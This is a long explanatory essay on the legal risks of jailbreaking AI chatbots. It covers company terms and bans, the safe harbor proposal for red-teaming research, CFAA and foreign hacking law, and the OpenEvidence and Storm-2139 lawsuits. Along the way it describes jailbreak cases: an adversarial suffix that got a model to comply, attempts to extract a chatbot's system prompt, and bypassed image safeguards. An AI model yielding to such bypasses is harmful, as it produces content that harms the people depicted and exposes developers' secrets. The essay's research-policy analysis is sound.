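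OpenAI reports sexual material involving children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports it to the authorities. Neither company's policy exempts testers.

A banned user can appeal. OpenAI says it will reverse a decision if the appeal succeeds, but warns that misusing the complaints process can bring further action. SpaceXSI takes appeals by e-mail. Neither company's terms set a deadline for an answer or provide for an outside reviewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all refuse refunds to banned users unless the law requires them. Under Anthropic's policy, using another account to get around a ban is a further violation.

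It is much harder to find out how often any of this happens. Davidson and colleagues mention that xAI had said it would suspend people who used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Users nonetheless made at least 20,000 sexualized images in the weeks after Christmas 2025. But banning everyone who tried to get past a refusal would remove over a quarter of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey.

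### Known bans

The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated the image generator Midjourney. In January 2024, he and a co-author reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues write that the lost subscriptions in such a case soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and that new accounts are hard to open because the company blocks credit cards and e-mail addresses.

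Southen was checking for copying, which makes him closer to the toaster testers than to someone asking for a weapon. Customers would want to know if a picture is a copy, because publishing it could get them into legal trouble. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten people who knowingly infringe someone's rights and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This account comes from a paper with 23 authors, including Southen, and the paper doesn't include Midjourney's version.

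The same paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, another chatbot company, had also suspended people doing research in the public interest, though Midjourney did so most often. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether those suspensions were unfair. A researcher who sends a thousand requests for malware looks a lot like a criminal who wants it, so some of the suspensions may have been reasonable mistakes.

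In October 2026 a user who goes by @log4j reported that OpenAI had banned him over reverse engineering. The reason for the ban is known only from his own account. OpenAI's rule against reverse-engineering its services is separate from its rule on safeguards, so his case reveals little about how the company treats jailbreakers.

These few cases don't establish how likely a ban is. People who keep their accounts have nothing to post about, and people who lost an account for good reason may prefer not to mention it. Even Longpre and colleagues called OpenAI's enforcement "often lax". A hobbyist who gets a model to write rude poems probably runs a small risk. A researcher's testing is more likely to be flagged, and losing the account would be much worse for her if all her other projects depend on it.

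### What a breach can cost beyond the account

Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's customers agree to indemnify the company, which means covering its losses and legal bills that result from their use of the service. If someone jailbreaks Claude and publishes a lie about a neighbor, and the neighbor sues Anthropic, the consumer terms say that, on paper, Anthropic could make the jailbreaker pay its legal bills, with no upper limit. Anthropic's own liability to the jailbreaker is capped at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organizations.

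OpenAI's contract sends most disputes to a private arbitrator, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Either side may still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, but this exception is far more useful to OpenAI than to its customers. Users who think their bans were unfair must each bring their own case, before an arbitrator or in a small-claims court, because they have also agreed not to join a class action.

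In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, call it "questionable" whether a court would enforce such terms. When they wrote, the only enforcement had been account suspensions by some developers. None had gone to court for damages or an injunction.

Their main argument begins with ownership. A company that licenses a film can set conditions because it owns the copyright. AI developers probably don't own a copyright in what their models write, and may not own one in the weights either, so it is unclear what they are licensing. They could still rely on ordinary contract law, but in the United States that is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. A contract that lets one company control what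 everybody does with a text nobody owns begins to resemble a private copyright. The strength of the argument depends partly on which federal court hears the case.

The argument is weaker against a rule on jailbreaking than against some other terms. Henderson and Lemley expect rules against competing with the developer to do worse in court than rules about responsible use. A ban on bypassing safeguards also concerns how a person behaves on the company's own computers, before the model produces any output that someone could own. They point out that the law treats access to information differently from copying it. A developer that sued a jailbreaker might well persuade a court that he broke a valid contract.

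The developer would then have to prove its loss from the breach, because contract damages normally compensate for a loss. Generating one gory scene uses only a few seconds of computing. Someone who published a universal jailbreak that kept a team of engineers busy for a month would have caused a real expense, but it would be difficult to prove how much of it came from him rather than from the hundred people who copied him. Few hobbyists could pay the damages anyway. Suing a member of the public for showing that its product was unsafe would also be bad publicity for the developer.

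Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable, including that the terms discourage honest research. They admit that this would leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful misuse. They want legislators, not companies, to draw the line between good and bad uses.

For most jailbreakers, then, the contractual penalty to worry about is losing their account. (Anti-hacking law determines whether breaking the terms can also amount to hacking.) But a threat can change people's behavior even if no one carries it out, and Longpre and colleagues were concerned about this effect.

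### The 2024 comparison of company policies

In a paper published on March 5, 2024, Longpre and colleagues looked at seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each, they checked what access outsiders had to the model, whether the company paid for reports of security flaws, whether it protected testers from lawsuits, and how it enforced its rules.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in any detail how they caught violations. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they blocked something. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, and at none of the others. (So Southen's complaint concerned one of the few companies that had one.)

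OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for people who found conventional security flaws, but not for those who got a model to produce hate speech or abusive images. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which made the protection much weaker because they could decide afterwards that it didn't apply.

Cohere, which sells models to businesses, was more generous in allowing intentional stress testing and attacks on its model, as long as testers reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the result. It didn't explicitly promise not to sue.

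### The evidence that the rules deter research

The paper's evidence of deterrence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers delayed or narrowed their work because they didn't know what would get them suspended. Many waited to see what happened to others. Some chose safer topics, such as text instead of images, because images were more likely to cause offense. Some showed their findings only to close contacts, which kept them from people who might have checked or used them.

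They also described favoritism. Several companies had programs that gave selected researchers better access, but applicants without connections might never hear back, and there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

This evidence is anecdotal. There is no count of abandoned studies, and people campaigning for protection collected the stories. They acknowledge that their sample left out researchers who had been scared off entirely and moved to other work, so the stories probably understate the problem.

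Researchers' choice of models gave some evidence that the risk of account bans affected their work. Much of the testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because, according to Longpre and colleagues, nobody can suspend a researcher who runs the model on her own machine. Another reason may have been that researchers can examine the inner workings of a downloaded model, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. Either way, the closed products that millions of people were using received less attention.

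Supporters of the safe harbor proposal feared that AI companies would respond to unwelcome research as social media companies had, with account suspensions and lawyers' letters. Losing an account is a bigger obstacle in AI research, because anyone can see a public social media post but a chatbot's answers are private. An early sign of conflict came when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, which is very different from suing a student, but the argument might still have worried student researchers.

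### What the proposal asks of each side

Longpre and colleagues asked each company for two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue or threaten to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat such research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any of its terms that would prevent the research. If someone else took the researcher to court, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

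Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts to leave good-faith researchers' accounts alone and run a transparent appeals process for its mistakes. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its business. If Anthropic made that promise, its rule about reputational harm could no longer apply to good-faith researchers.

The company would still have to tell researchers from criminals, and the paper suggests two ways to do it. Universities or nonprofit groups could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the organization's account keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as the go-between for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep its ordinary checks and review suspensions afterwards, preferably with an independent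 reviewer.

An appendix to the safe harbor proposal combines advance registration with appeals. Researchers would register their names, institutions, topics and timetable before they began. If the company's systems later flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If the researcher had registered, staff would check whether she belonged to a recognized institution, whether the forbidden prompts matched her plan, and whether she had broken the reporting rules. A researcher who was suspended anyway could appeal, and the company would have to answer within perhaps 30 days.

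In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not invade anyone's privacy, destroy data, disrupt the service or make it worse for other users. If they came across someone's personal data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. Trying out a jailbreak on a public website for children would be a clear violation. A hobbyist who posted a working jailbreak as soon as he found it would also lose his protection, even if his motives were harmless.

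In an open letter, more than 350 signatories asked companies for the same two protections. Eight of the paper's authors introduced the letter in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. They wrote that the companies' rules were aimed at malicious users but also hindered research that the companies themselves said they wanted.

### How the companies responded

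OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in late January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the paper and before the letter came out. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change as the closest to a full legal safe harbor at any of the seven companies, but they weren't sure what it covered. They had e-mailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policies applied to research and got no reply.

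Since then, some terms have become stricter for researchers and others more lenient. By October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies forbade unsolicited safety testing, which is hard to reconcile with welcoming outside researchers unless the safe harbor counts as solicitation. Anthropic now lets testers ask for authorization in advance. The researchers had found no appeals process at Anthropic in 2024, but its consumer terms now direct suspended users to one. SpaceXSI also offers appeals. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but companies with hundreds of millions of customers would have needed an appeals process anyway.

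An appeal falls well short of what the letter asked for, because it doesn't oblige the company to accept good-faith research as a reason to restore the account. In 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still warning of gaps in the existing safe harbors. That year HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbor text for AI testing that others could adopt.

### Who decides good faith, and who could fake it

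Longpre and colleagues borrowed their definition of good faith from a 2022 policy of the US Justice Department. It requires that a person access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or fix a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve safety. They extended the definition from security flaws to any output a company forbids. The word "solely" fits poorly with hobbyists, whose main purpose is enjoyment, and might fit poorly with professionals, whose motives are also mixed. A sensible reviewer would look at what the person did, and above all at whether they reported the flaw.

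The company should not be the only reviewer, because it has an obvious interest in finding bad faith behind an embarrassing result. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to justify their actions in court. That is fairer, but a researcher gets to court only after the company has sued her, and most people would have given up long before then. The independent reviewer they suggest for suspended accounts would probably protect more people than the right to a defense in court, as long as companies didn't choose the reviewers themselves.

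A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, but under the paper's proposal, protection depends on how people behave, which someone checks afterwards. Someone who sends a blackmail letter has broken the law and so can't claim protection. This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbor. Fear of a lawsuit over the terms of service never deterred blackmailers, so a company gives up almost nothing by promising not to sue honest people.

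This argument is less convincing for account bans. A ban stops a misuser immediately, whereas a later review comes after he has got what he wanted. If he has registered a plausible project, the company may delay the ban long enough for him to succeed. Requiring a university to vouch for him makes this harder, because he has to deceive the university first and it will have to answer for him later. The company could also leave its classifiers running on protected accounts. This wouldn't hinder people who are testing the classifiers, and it would block some of the worst requests from anyone else. Some risk remains, and "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" itself calls for more evidence on the trade-off.

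The technical safe harbor is thus the riskier promise for a company to make and the more useful one for a researcher. Henderson, who helped write both papers, has argued that the rules discourage research and that courts might not enforce them. Both claims can be true, because a company can close an account without a court's help.

### What a company cannot promise

Neither safe harbor can stop a criminal prosecution, because the government decides whether to bring one. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration can change that policy. The policy was also written for security flaws, so it may not help someone who found a way to make a chatbot praise forced labor.

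A company's written statement that it authorized the testing can still help indirectly, because a prosecutor will then find it harder to argue that the tester had no permission. It doesn't help when the output itself is illegal, and in some places knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to issue clear guidance on this kind of testing and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors, which might need legislation. Until governments do this, testers have to let someone with legal authority check whether an image generator will produce such images.

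### People without an institution

The proposal is least satisfying for members of the public. Its legal safe harbor is open to "anyone" who follows the rules, an approach based on earlier work on social media which held that protection should depend on what people do, not who they are. Under the appendix on accounts, however, a company should first check whether a person belongs to a recognized institution. Southen is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an institution, so Midjourney could have kept suspending him under this procedure.

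One practical reason for this is that an institution can check identities and take the blame, while a company can't interview every stranger who claims to be doing research. Nonprofit groups could sponsor outsiders instead. The paper names several that might approve researchers, including EleutherAI, which began as an online community of volunteers. An unaffiliated researcher with a clear plan might persuade such a group to vouch for her. But a hobbyist who decides on impulse to see what a new model will do isn't going to fill in a form listing investigators and a timeline.

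The form wouldn't help the parent either, and OpenAI's 2024 extension for "academic" research doesn't seem to cover her. If the children's chatbot runs on Claude, she can report what it told her when she asked a plain question, because Anthropic invites anyone who comes across a harmful answer to report it. But to report the answers she got by bypassing its safeguards, she would have to admit to doing something for which the policy required permission.

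## 2020 to 2026: Whether a jailbreak counts as hacking

A company can ban a jailbreaker for breaking its terms without accusing them of hacking, which is a far more serious accusation because it can lead to prison. In the United States, whether a jailbreak counts as hacking depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the Act in 1986, when the internet had only about 2,000 computers, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns to narrow the Act, complains that Congress never explained what the Act's central terms mean.

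### What the Act forbids

The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) explain in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that courts treat any computer connected to the internet as protected. Someone who types a prompt into ChatGPT does so intentionally and gets information back, so the argument is mostly about authorization.

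A person with an account has permission to use the service, so a prosecutor would probably accuse a jailbreaker of exceeding authorized access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines this as using authorized access to a computer to obtain or alter "information in the computer" that the user isn't entitled to obtain or alter. It is unclear how this definition applies to text that didn't exist until the model wrote it.

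Victims can also sue, but they must prove, among other things, at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent appeal. The Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense as a loss, so a developer could try to include its engineers' time, but responding to a jailbreak that produced one gory scene is unlikely to cost that much.

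In criminal cases, obtaining information worth more than a separate $5,000 threshold can turn a misdemeanor into a felony. Kilovaty (2024) admits in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that it isn't clear how to value what a jailbreaker obtains. Instructions for a bomb might have no lawful market price, even though a harmless film script might sell.

Another part of the Act covers people who knowingly send a program, code or command and intentionally damage a computer by doing so. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this unlikely to cover attacks that only send queries and get wrong answers back, since such attacks leave the system intact. An ordinary jailbreak also leaves the system intact. But prosecutors have used this provision against people who overwhelmed a system with traffic, so an automated test that kept other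 customers from using a chatbot could put the tester at real legal risk.

### Breaking a website's rules

For years federal appeals courts disagreed about people who had permission to use a computer but used it in a forbidden way. In 2020, by Siva Kumar and colleagues' count, four of these courts held that using a computer for an improper purpose, usually in breach of a policy or terms of service, could exceed authorized access. Three held that the person also had to get past a technical barrier. Breaking a website's terms might therefore have been a federal crime in Boston but not in San Francisco.

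That uncertainty worried researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination. Alan Mislove, who later wrote the White House statement about DEF CON 31, and Christopher Wilson were computer scientists at Northeastern University. They planned to post fictitious jobs and applicants on hiring websites to see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked applicants. They would have stated in every posting and profile that the job or applicant wasn't real. But the sites' terms forbade fake accounts and false information, so in 2016 Mislove, Wilson and others challenged the CFAA in court on free-speech grounds.

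In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), originally *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He therefore didn't need to decide the free-speech question, and dismissed the case as moot. His reasoning didn't depend on the good intentions of the researchers who sued, so it would help a novelist or a hobbyist as much as a professor. But other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

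The Supreme Court took up the disagreement a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up information in a law enforcement database for an unofficial purpose, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was allowed into the database. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" approach. A person either may or may not enter a particular part of a computer, and his reasons for entering don't matter. The Court left open whether a contract alone could bar entry, which EFF regrets.

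A personal warning can affect whether the Act applies. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held in 2022 that the Act probably doesn't forbid copying data from a public website against the owner's wishes. But according to EFF, the court also reaffirmed that the owner of a site that isn't fully public can invoke the Act against a user it has personally told to stop. If OpenAI bans a hobbyist and tells him in writing not to return, and he then opens another account under a false name, he has a much weaker argument that he had permission to use the service, even if his purpose is harmless.

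In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered what "access" means in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose software shopped on Amazon for its customers. Cooley reports that the court defined access as "entering a computer system itself" and decided that the customers, not Perplexity, had probably done so. Perplexity's software worked through the customer's own computer, and the court warned that different facts could change the result. The court was ruling on a temporary order, before any trial.

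The definition helps users who jailbreak AI a little. If access means entering, someone who logged in with permission entered lawfully, and his accuser has to identify a closed part of the system that he then got into. The definition also suggests that someone who publishes a jailbreak doesn't himself access a computer when a stranger uses the jailbreak, although he might still be liable for helping. But a user who tells an AI agent to break into somebody else's website can't assume that the agent's developer will be held responsible instead.

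### What the Justice Department's 2022 policy protects

Justice Department policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. Longpre and colleagues took their definition of good faith from this policy. EFF calls it an important step but notes that it applies only to the department. Companies can still sue, and states have their own hacking laws. California's defines access more broadly than the CFAA does.

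The department also gave examples of conduct that would not by itself justify federal charges, including embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, as Mislove and Wilson had planned to do. So the policy gives some protection to people whose only offense is breaking a website's terms, even if they weren't doing research.

In a summary revised in July 2025, EFF still described the policy as one on security research, which leaves AI safety testers unsure whether it covers them. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a poison could argue that a failed safeguard is a security flaw in the ordinary sense of the term. That argument would be sensible, but the tester would be relying on a prosecutor to agree.

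### Whether a safeguard is a gate

Scholars disagree mainly about whether a safeguard keeps a user out of part of a computer or limits what a user who already has access may get from it.

Before chatbots were popular, Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote about attacks on systems that classify images or files. In one attack, researchers added noise to X-rays so that a system labeled abnormal ones as normal. In another, researchers got an antivirus program to pass ransomware as harmless by adding innocent code from an online gaming repository. The attackers were legitimate users who sent queries and got answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that they bypassed no technical barrier and only tricked the system into giving a wrong response. Jailbreaking is similar, except that the user wants a forbidden answer instead of a wrong one.

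The paper also concluded that such an attack would be lawful under the broader reading of the Act, because it broke none of the terms of service in the paper's example. Those terms, based on Google's, forbade things like reverse engineering and scraping. Today's AI companies forbid bypassing safeguards, so a jailbreaker now depends on the narrower reading. The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would adopt a narrow reading in *Van Buren*, and argued that this would make machine learning more secure in the long run.

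Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney returned to the subject after chatbots arrived. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* examined different types of prompt injection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Treating the types separately makes sense because getting a model to print a company's secret instructions and getting it to write something rude raise different questions about what the user was entitled to obtain.

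Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that jailbreaking, which he calls prompt injection, violates the Act. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* starts from *Van Buren* and treats a gate as code that stops a user from doing something. AI developers use code to separate permitted content from forbidden content, so Kilovaty reasons that a user who knowingly gets around that code has gone through a closed gate. In his view, the user has also obtained information, since it makes little difference whether the computer had stored it or generated it on request. He argues that the user has acted intentionally too, and his example is a string of odd letters and symbols that nobody would type by accident. Researchers added it to a request for a post encouraging drunk driving, and the model complied after refusing the same request without the string.

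He supports the first step by comparing jailbreaking with SQL injection, an established way of breaking into databases. The attacker types a database command where the program expects input such as a name, and the database runs it. Courts and scholars readily call SQL injection hacking.

The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks. SQL injection typically exposes existing records that the attacker has no right to see, such as other customers' addresses. The novelist's gory scene was not stored in a restricted part of the computer, and it belonged to nobody. A database program is also supposed to keep a programmer's commands separate from what users type. *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed by the medical AI company OpenEvidence, explains that a language model instead receives its operator's instructions and the user's words together. The developer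 also invites every customer to type into the chatbot.

A library offers a closer comparison. A reader who keeps rewording a question until a librarian answers something she was told not to discuss may have behaved badly, but he hasn't gone anywhere he wasn't allowed, as he would have by picking the lock on the archive. Persuading her to fetch a confidential file from the archive is much closer to picking the lock. This would explain why extracting a company's hidden instructions is legally riskier than getting a model to tell a dirty joke.

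Kilovaty anticipates one of the main objections, which draws on the work of Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump" and argues that only getting past a real barrier is a crime. Kilovaty concedes that this distinction is difficult to apply to AI, because nobody knows how good a safeguard has to be to count as a real barrier. He suggests that the law may need to look more at the user's intent and at what the model produced. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), the fuller version of his argument, proposes ways to limit prosecution to a small set of harmful and dangerous cases.

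That limit is sensible policy, but it doesn't follow from the argument. If a safeguard is a gate, the novelist went through it just as the malware writer did, and she would have committed a crime even if prosecutors chose not to charge her. So would many of the Britons in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried to get past a refusal, if they had succeeded and been subject to American law. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Van Buren*, in part, that a broad reading of the Act would make criminals of millions of ordinary people. Courts have also read the Act narrowly in civil suits, because the same words define a crime.

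Siva Kumar and colleagues have the better argument about refusals that come from a model's training. Kilovaty's argument is stronger for a safety classifier, because it stands between the user and the answer, and strongest where a company adjusts its safeguards for people it has verified. If approved biologists can get answers that other customers can't, the safeguard starts to resemble a lock. Someone who poses as a biologist to get those answers has lied about who they are as well as worded a prompt cleverly. A court could treat that as unauthorized access without deciding whether ordinary jailbreaks are too.

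### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In 2025 OpenEvidence sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health, in a dispute over false identities and clever prompts. OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot that gives licensed health professionals free, unlimited access. It alleged that Pathway had tried to get the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern how it answers, much as Kevin Liu had got Bing's. The other two suits made similar allegations. None of the three suits accused a competitor of obtaining harmful output.

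OpenEvidence sued Pathway first, in February 2025, along with Pathway's chief medical officer, a doctor in Montreal. OpenEvidence alleged that he had registered using the professional identification number of someone in Florida, then tried dozens of times to extract the system prompt. It claimed trade secret theft, hacking under the CFAA, violation of Section 1201, breach of contract and unfair competition.

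OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's products, which it compared to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It compared prompt injection to sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. The comparison helps jailbreakers, probably unintentionally, because most of them want unusual outputs from a model and aren't trying to learn its developer's secrets.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a very different account, describing a single 15-minute chat on a website that anyone could use without logging in. Pathway argued that the chatbot had revealed nothing and had only told the doctor, in various ways, that his question was outside its scope. It said that he had used his real name and, as a Canadian, had no American identification number to enter. It also said that OpenEvidence's technical lead had opened a Pathway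 account while posing as a physician.

Pathway argued that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites, and that someone who obtains nothing can't violate a law against obtaining information. OpenEvidence had counted its work on blocking Pathway's accounts toward the $5,000 loss. Pathway replied that the Act covers technical harm, such as corrupted files, and not the expense of shutting out a competitor. These were one side's arguments, and the one about obtaining nothing would be weaker in a criminal case, because the Act also punishes attempts. If the argument about loss is right, a developer can't sue a jailbreaker under the Act merely because it spent money banning him.

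No court ruled on these arguments in the Pathway case. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 but kept the right to refile its claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, OpenEvidence told another court it had settled with Veracity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

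In the Doximity case, which went further, OpenEvidence added Pathway as a defendant and dropped its trade-secrets claim, but kept its claims for hacking, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. It also claimed trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its annual report, records that on January 22, 2026 the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let the hacking claim proceed. The judge also let Doximity's counterclaims for false advertising and defamation proceed.

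That ruling doesn't establish that prompts alone can violate the CFAA. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and OpenEvidence had alleged more than prompting, since the dispute included accusations that Doximity had impersonated doctors. In October, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the two companies had settled, ending the last of the three suits.

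Even a final judgment would have been a poor guide for hobbyists, because competitors sue over commercial secrets and lost business, and they can afford to keep litigating. They may also sue for reasons that have little to do with the law. Doximity accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). A hobbyist with an account in his own name hasn't impersonated a doctor, and a developer doesn't lose customers to him when he gets its chatbot to swear. The one lesson for him in these suits is that he should give true information when a site restricts access to a particular profession.

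### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 involved much worse conduct. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members built tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and customers used them to make images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

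Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of using stolen customer credentials to get through the company's "authentication gates", and then of circumventing its safety measures to make harmful content. Using a stranger's credentials to enter a system is a familiar kind of hacking, even if the content requested is harmless. News of the case could easily give the impression that Microsoft had sued people only for jailbreaking.

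Microsoft sued three of the defendants over alleged unlawful access even though, as far as it could tell, they had not made anything that violated its terms. The case does not include the opposite example, someone who bypassed a safeguard through their own account. Microsoft's complaint used the word "gates" for the login but not for the safety measures. That fits the narrower reading of the Act, but the wording of a complaint doesn't bind a court, or Microsoft in a later case.

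Well before any trial in the suit, the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and members began blaming one another, some in e-mails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft also prepared to refer people to the police in the United States and elsewhere. It had identified two members in Illinois and Florida but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

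Hobbyists sometimes come across websites that offer free or cheap access to expensive models, and some of that access comes from stolen credentials. Knowingly using stolen access, even for harmless requests, carries far more legal risk than jailbreaking a model through one's own subscription.

### Crimes committed with the output

Other laws apply to what a person makes with a model and what he does with the output, and most of them apply with or without a jailbreak. A user who publishes a lie about his neighbor can face a defamation suit even if he didn't have to jailbreak the chatbot to get it written.

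The CFAA's damage provision makes it a crime to send harmful code and intentionally damage a computer with it. A researcher who gets a model to write working malware and studies it on her own isolated machine hasn't done that. If she releases it, or gives it to someone she knows will use it, having made it as a test won't protect her.

Making some images, such as sexual images of real children, is itself a crime. For images of adults, US federal law mainly targets publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Someone who jailbreaks an image generator to make such a fake and posts it can therefore face charges even if the jailbreak was legal.

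In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers check whether image generators will produce illegal material, the kind of government safe harbor Longpre and colleagues had asked for. Members of the public would still not be allowed to do this testing.

Kilovaty mentions malicious code, fake pornography and images of child abuse as reasons to apply hacking law to jailbreaks. But other laws already cover much of this conduct. Hacking law would mainly help when a person has obtained dangerous output, such as instructions for a weapon, and not yet used it. Police would understandably like to act at that point. A law aimed at obtaining such output would suit that purpose better than the CFAA, which applies in the same way whether the jailbreak produces weapon instructions or a limerick.

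### Britain, the European Union and Japan

An American reading of "access" doesn't help users in other countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways broader than the CFAA. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with the intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized, even if the attempt fails or causes no loss. The Act as passed had no exception for good-faith research.

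British courts have also given less weight to technical barriers. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts not assigned to her. The computer let her open them, but the judges held that permission to see some accounts did not cover the others. A British prosecutor could argue from this that permission to use a chatbot doesn't cover its forbidden answers. The jailbreaker could reply that the Computer Misuse Act concerns programs and data "held in" a computer, and that the computer didn't hold the answer until the model wrote it.

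The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" when the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Whether a refusal is a security measure is much the same question as whether it is a gate. The directive's preamble says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution, which is close to the result in *Sandvig*. But member states can go further than the directive requires, so users in Germany and France may face different rules.

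Japan's 1999 law on unauthorized access is more specific. It covers using someone else's identification code, or entering information or commands that get around an access control. It defines an access control as one that checks an identification code before letting the user in. An AI model's refusal depends on the question, not on who is asking, so an ordinary jailbreak does not easily fit that definition.

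Japan is stricter about malware, because creating it for use on other people's computers without a good reason can be a crime in itself. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man of creating ransomware, which he had written with help from chatbots, and gave him a suspended sentence. A researcher in Tokyo who asks a model for working malware therefore needs to consider and record her purpose earlier than a researcher in Texas does.

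### What this means for the four users

The blackmailer has the least to gain from these arguments, because prosecutors can charge him with extortion without mentioning the jailbreak. If a court did decide that the jailbreak was hacking, he could also face a felony charge under the CFAA for unauthorized access in furtherance of another crime.

A hobbyist who uses his own account and asks for silly or rude things is probably not a hacker under American law. He has broken the company's terms, but *Sandvig* and *Van Buren* both suggest that this isn't enough to make him one, and the company would struggle to show $5,000 in losses. He takes a bigger risk if he tries to extract secrets, borrows credentials, or comes back after the company has personally told him to stay away. His legal position is less certain in Britain, though it would be hard to justify spending public money on a prosecution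 over a rude poem.

The parent is in a similar position but is more sympathetic. If she enters a false birth date to see what the chatbot tells a twelve-year-old, she is doing roughly what Mislove and Wilson planned to do with their fictitious applicants. She isn't using another person's identity or reading another family's chats. A company that called her a hacker would have a weak case and would have to explain publicly what its product had told her.

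The unaffiliated researcher's many automated requests could slow the service for others, so she should stay within the company's limits. Inventing a credential to get into a program for verified scientists would closely resemble what OpenEvidence alleged. The Justice Department's policy may cover her, but the word "security" makes that uncertain, and the policy doesn't protect her from a lawsuit. Getting written permission before she starts would establish authorization more clearly than any of the case law, at least for the company that gives it.

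## 2024 to 2027: Whether copyright law forbids testing an AI model

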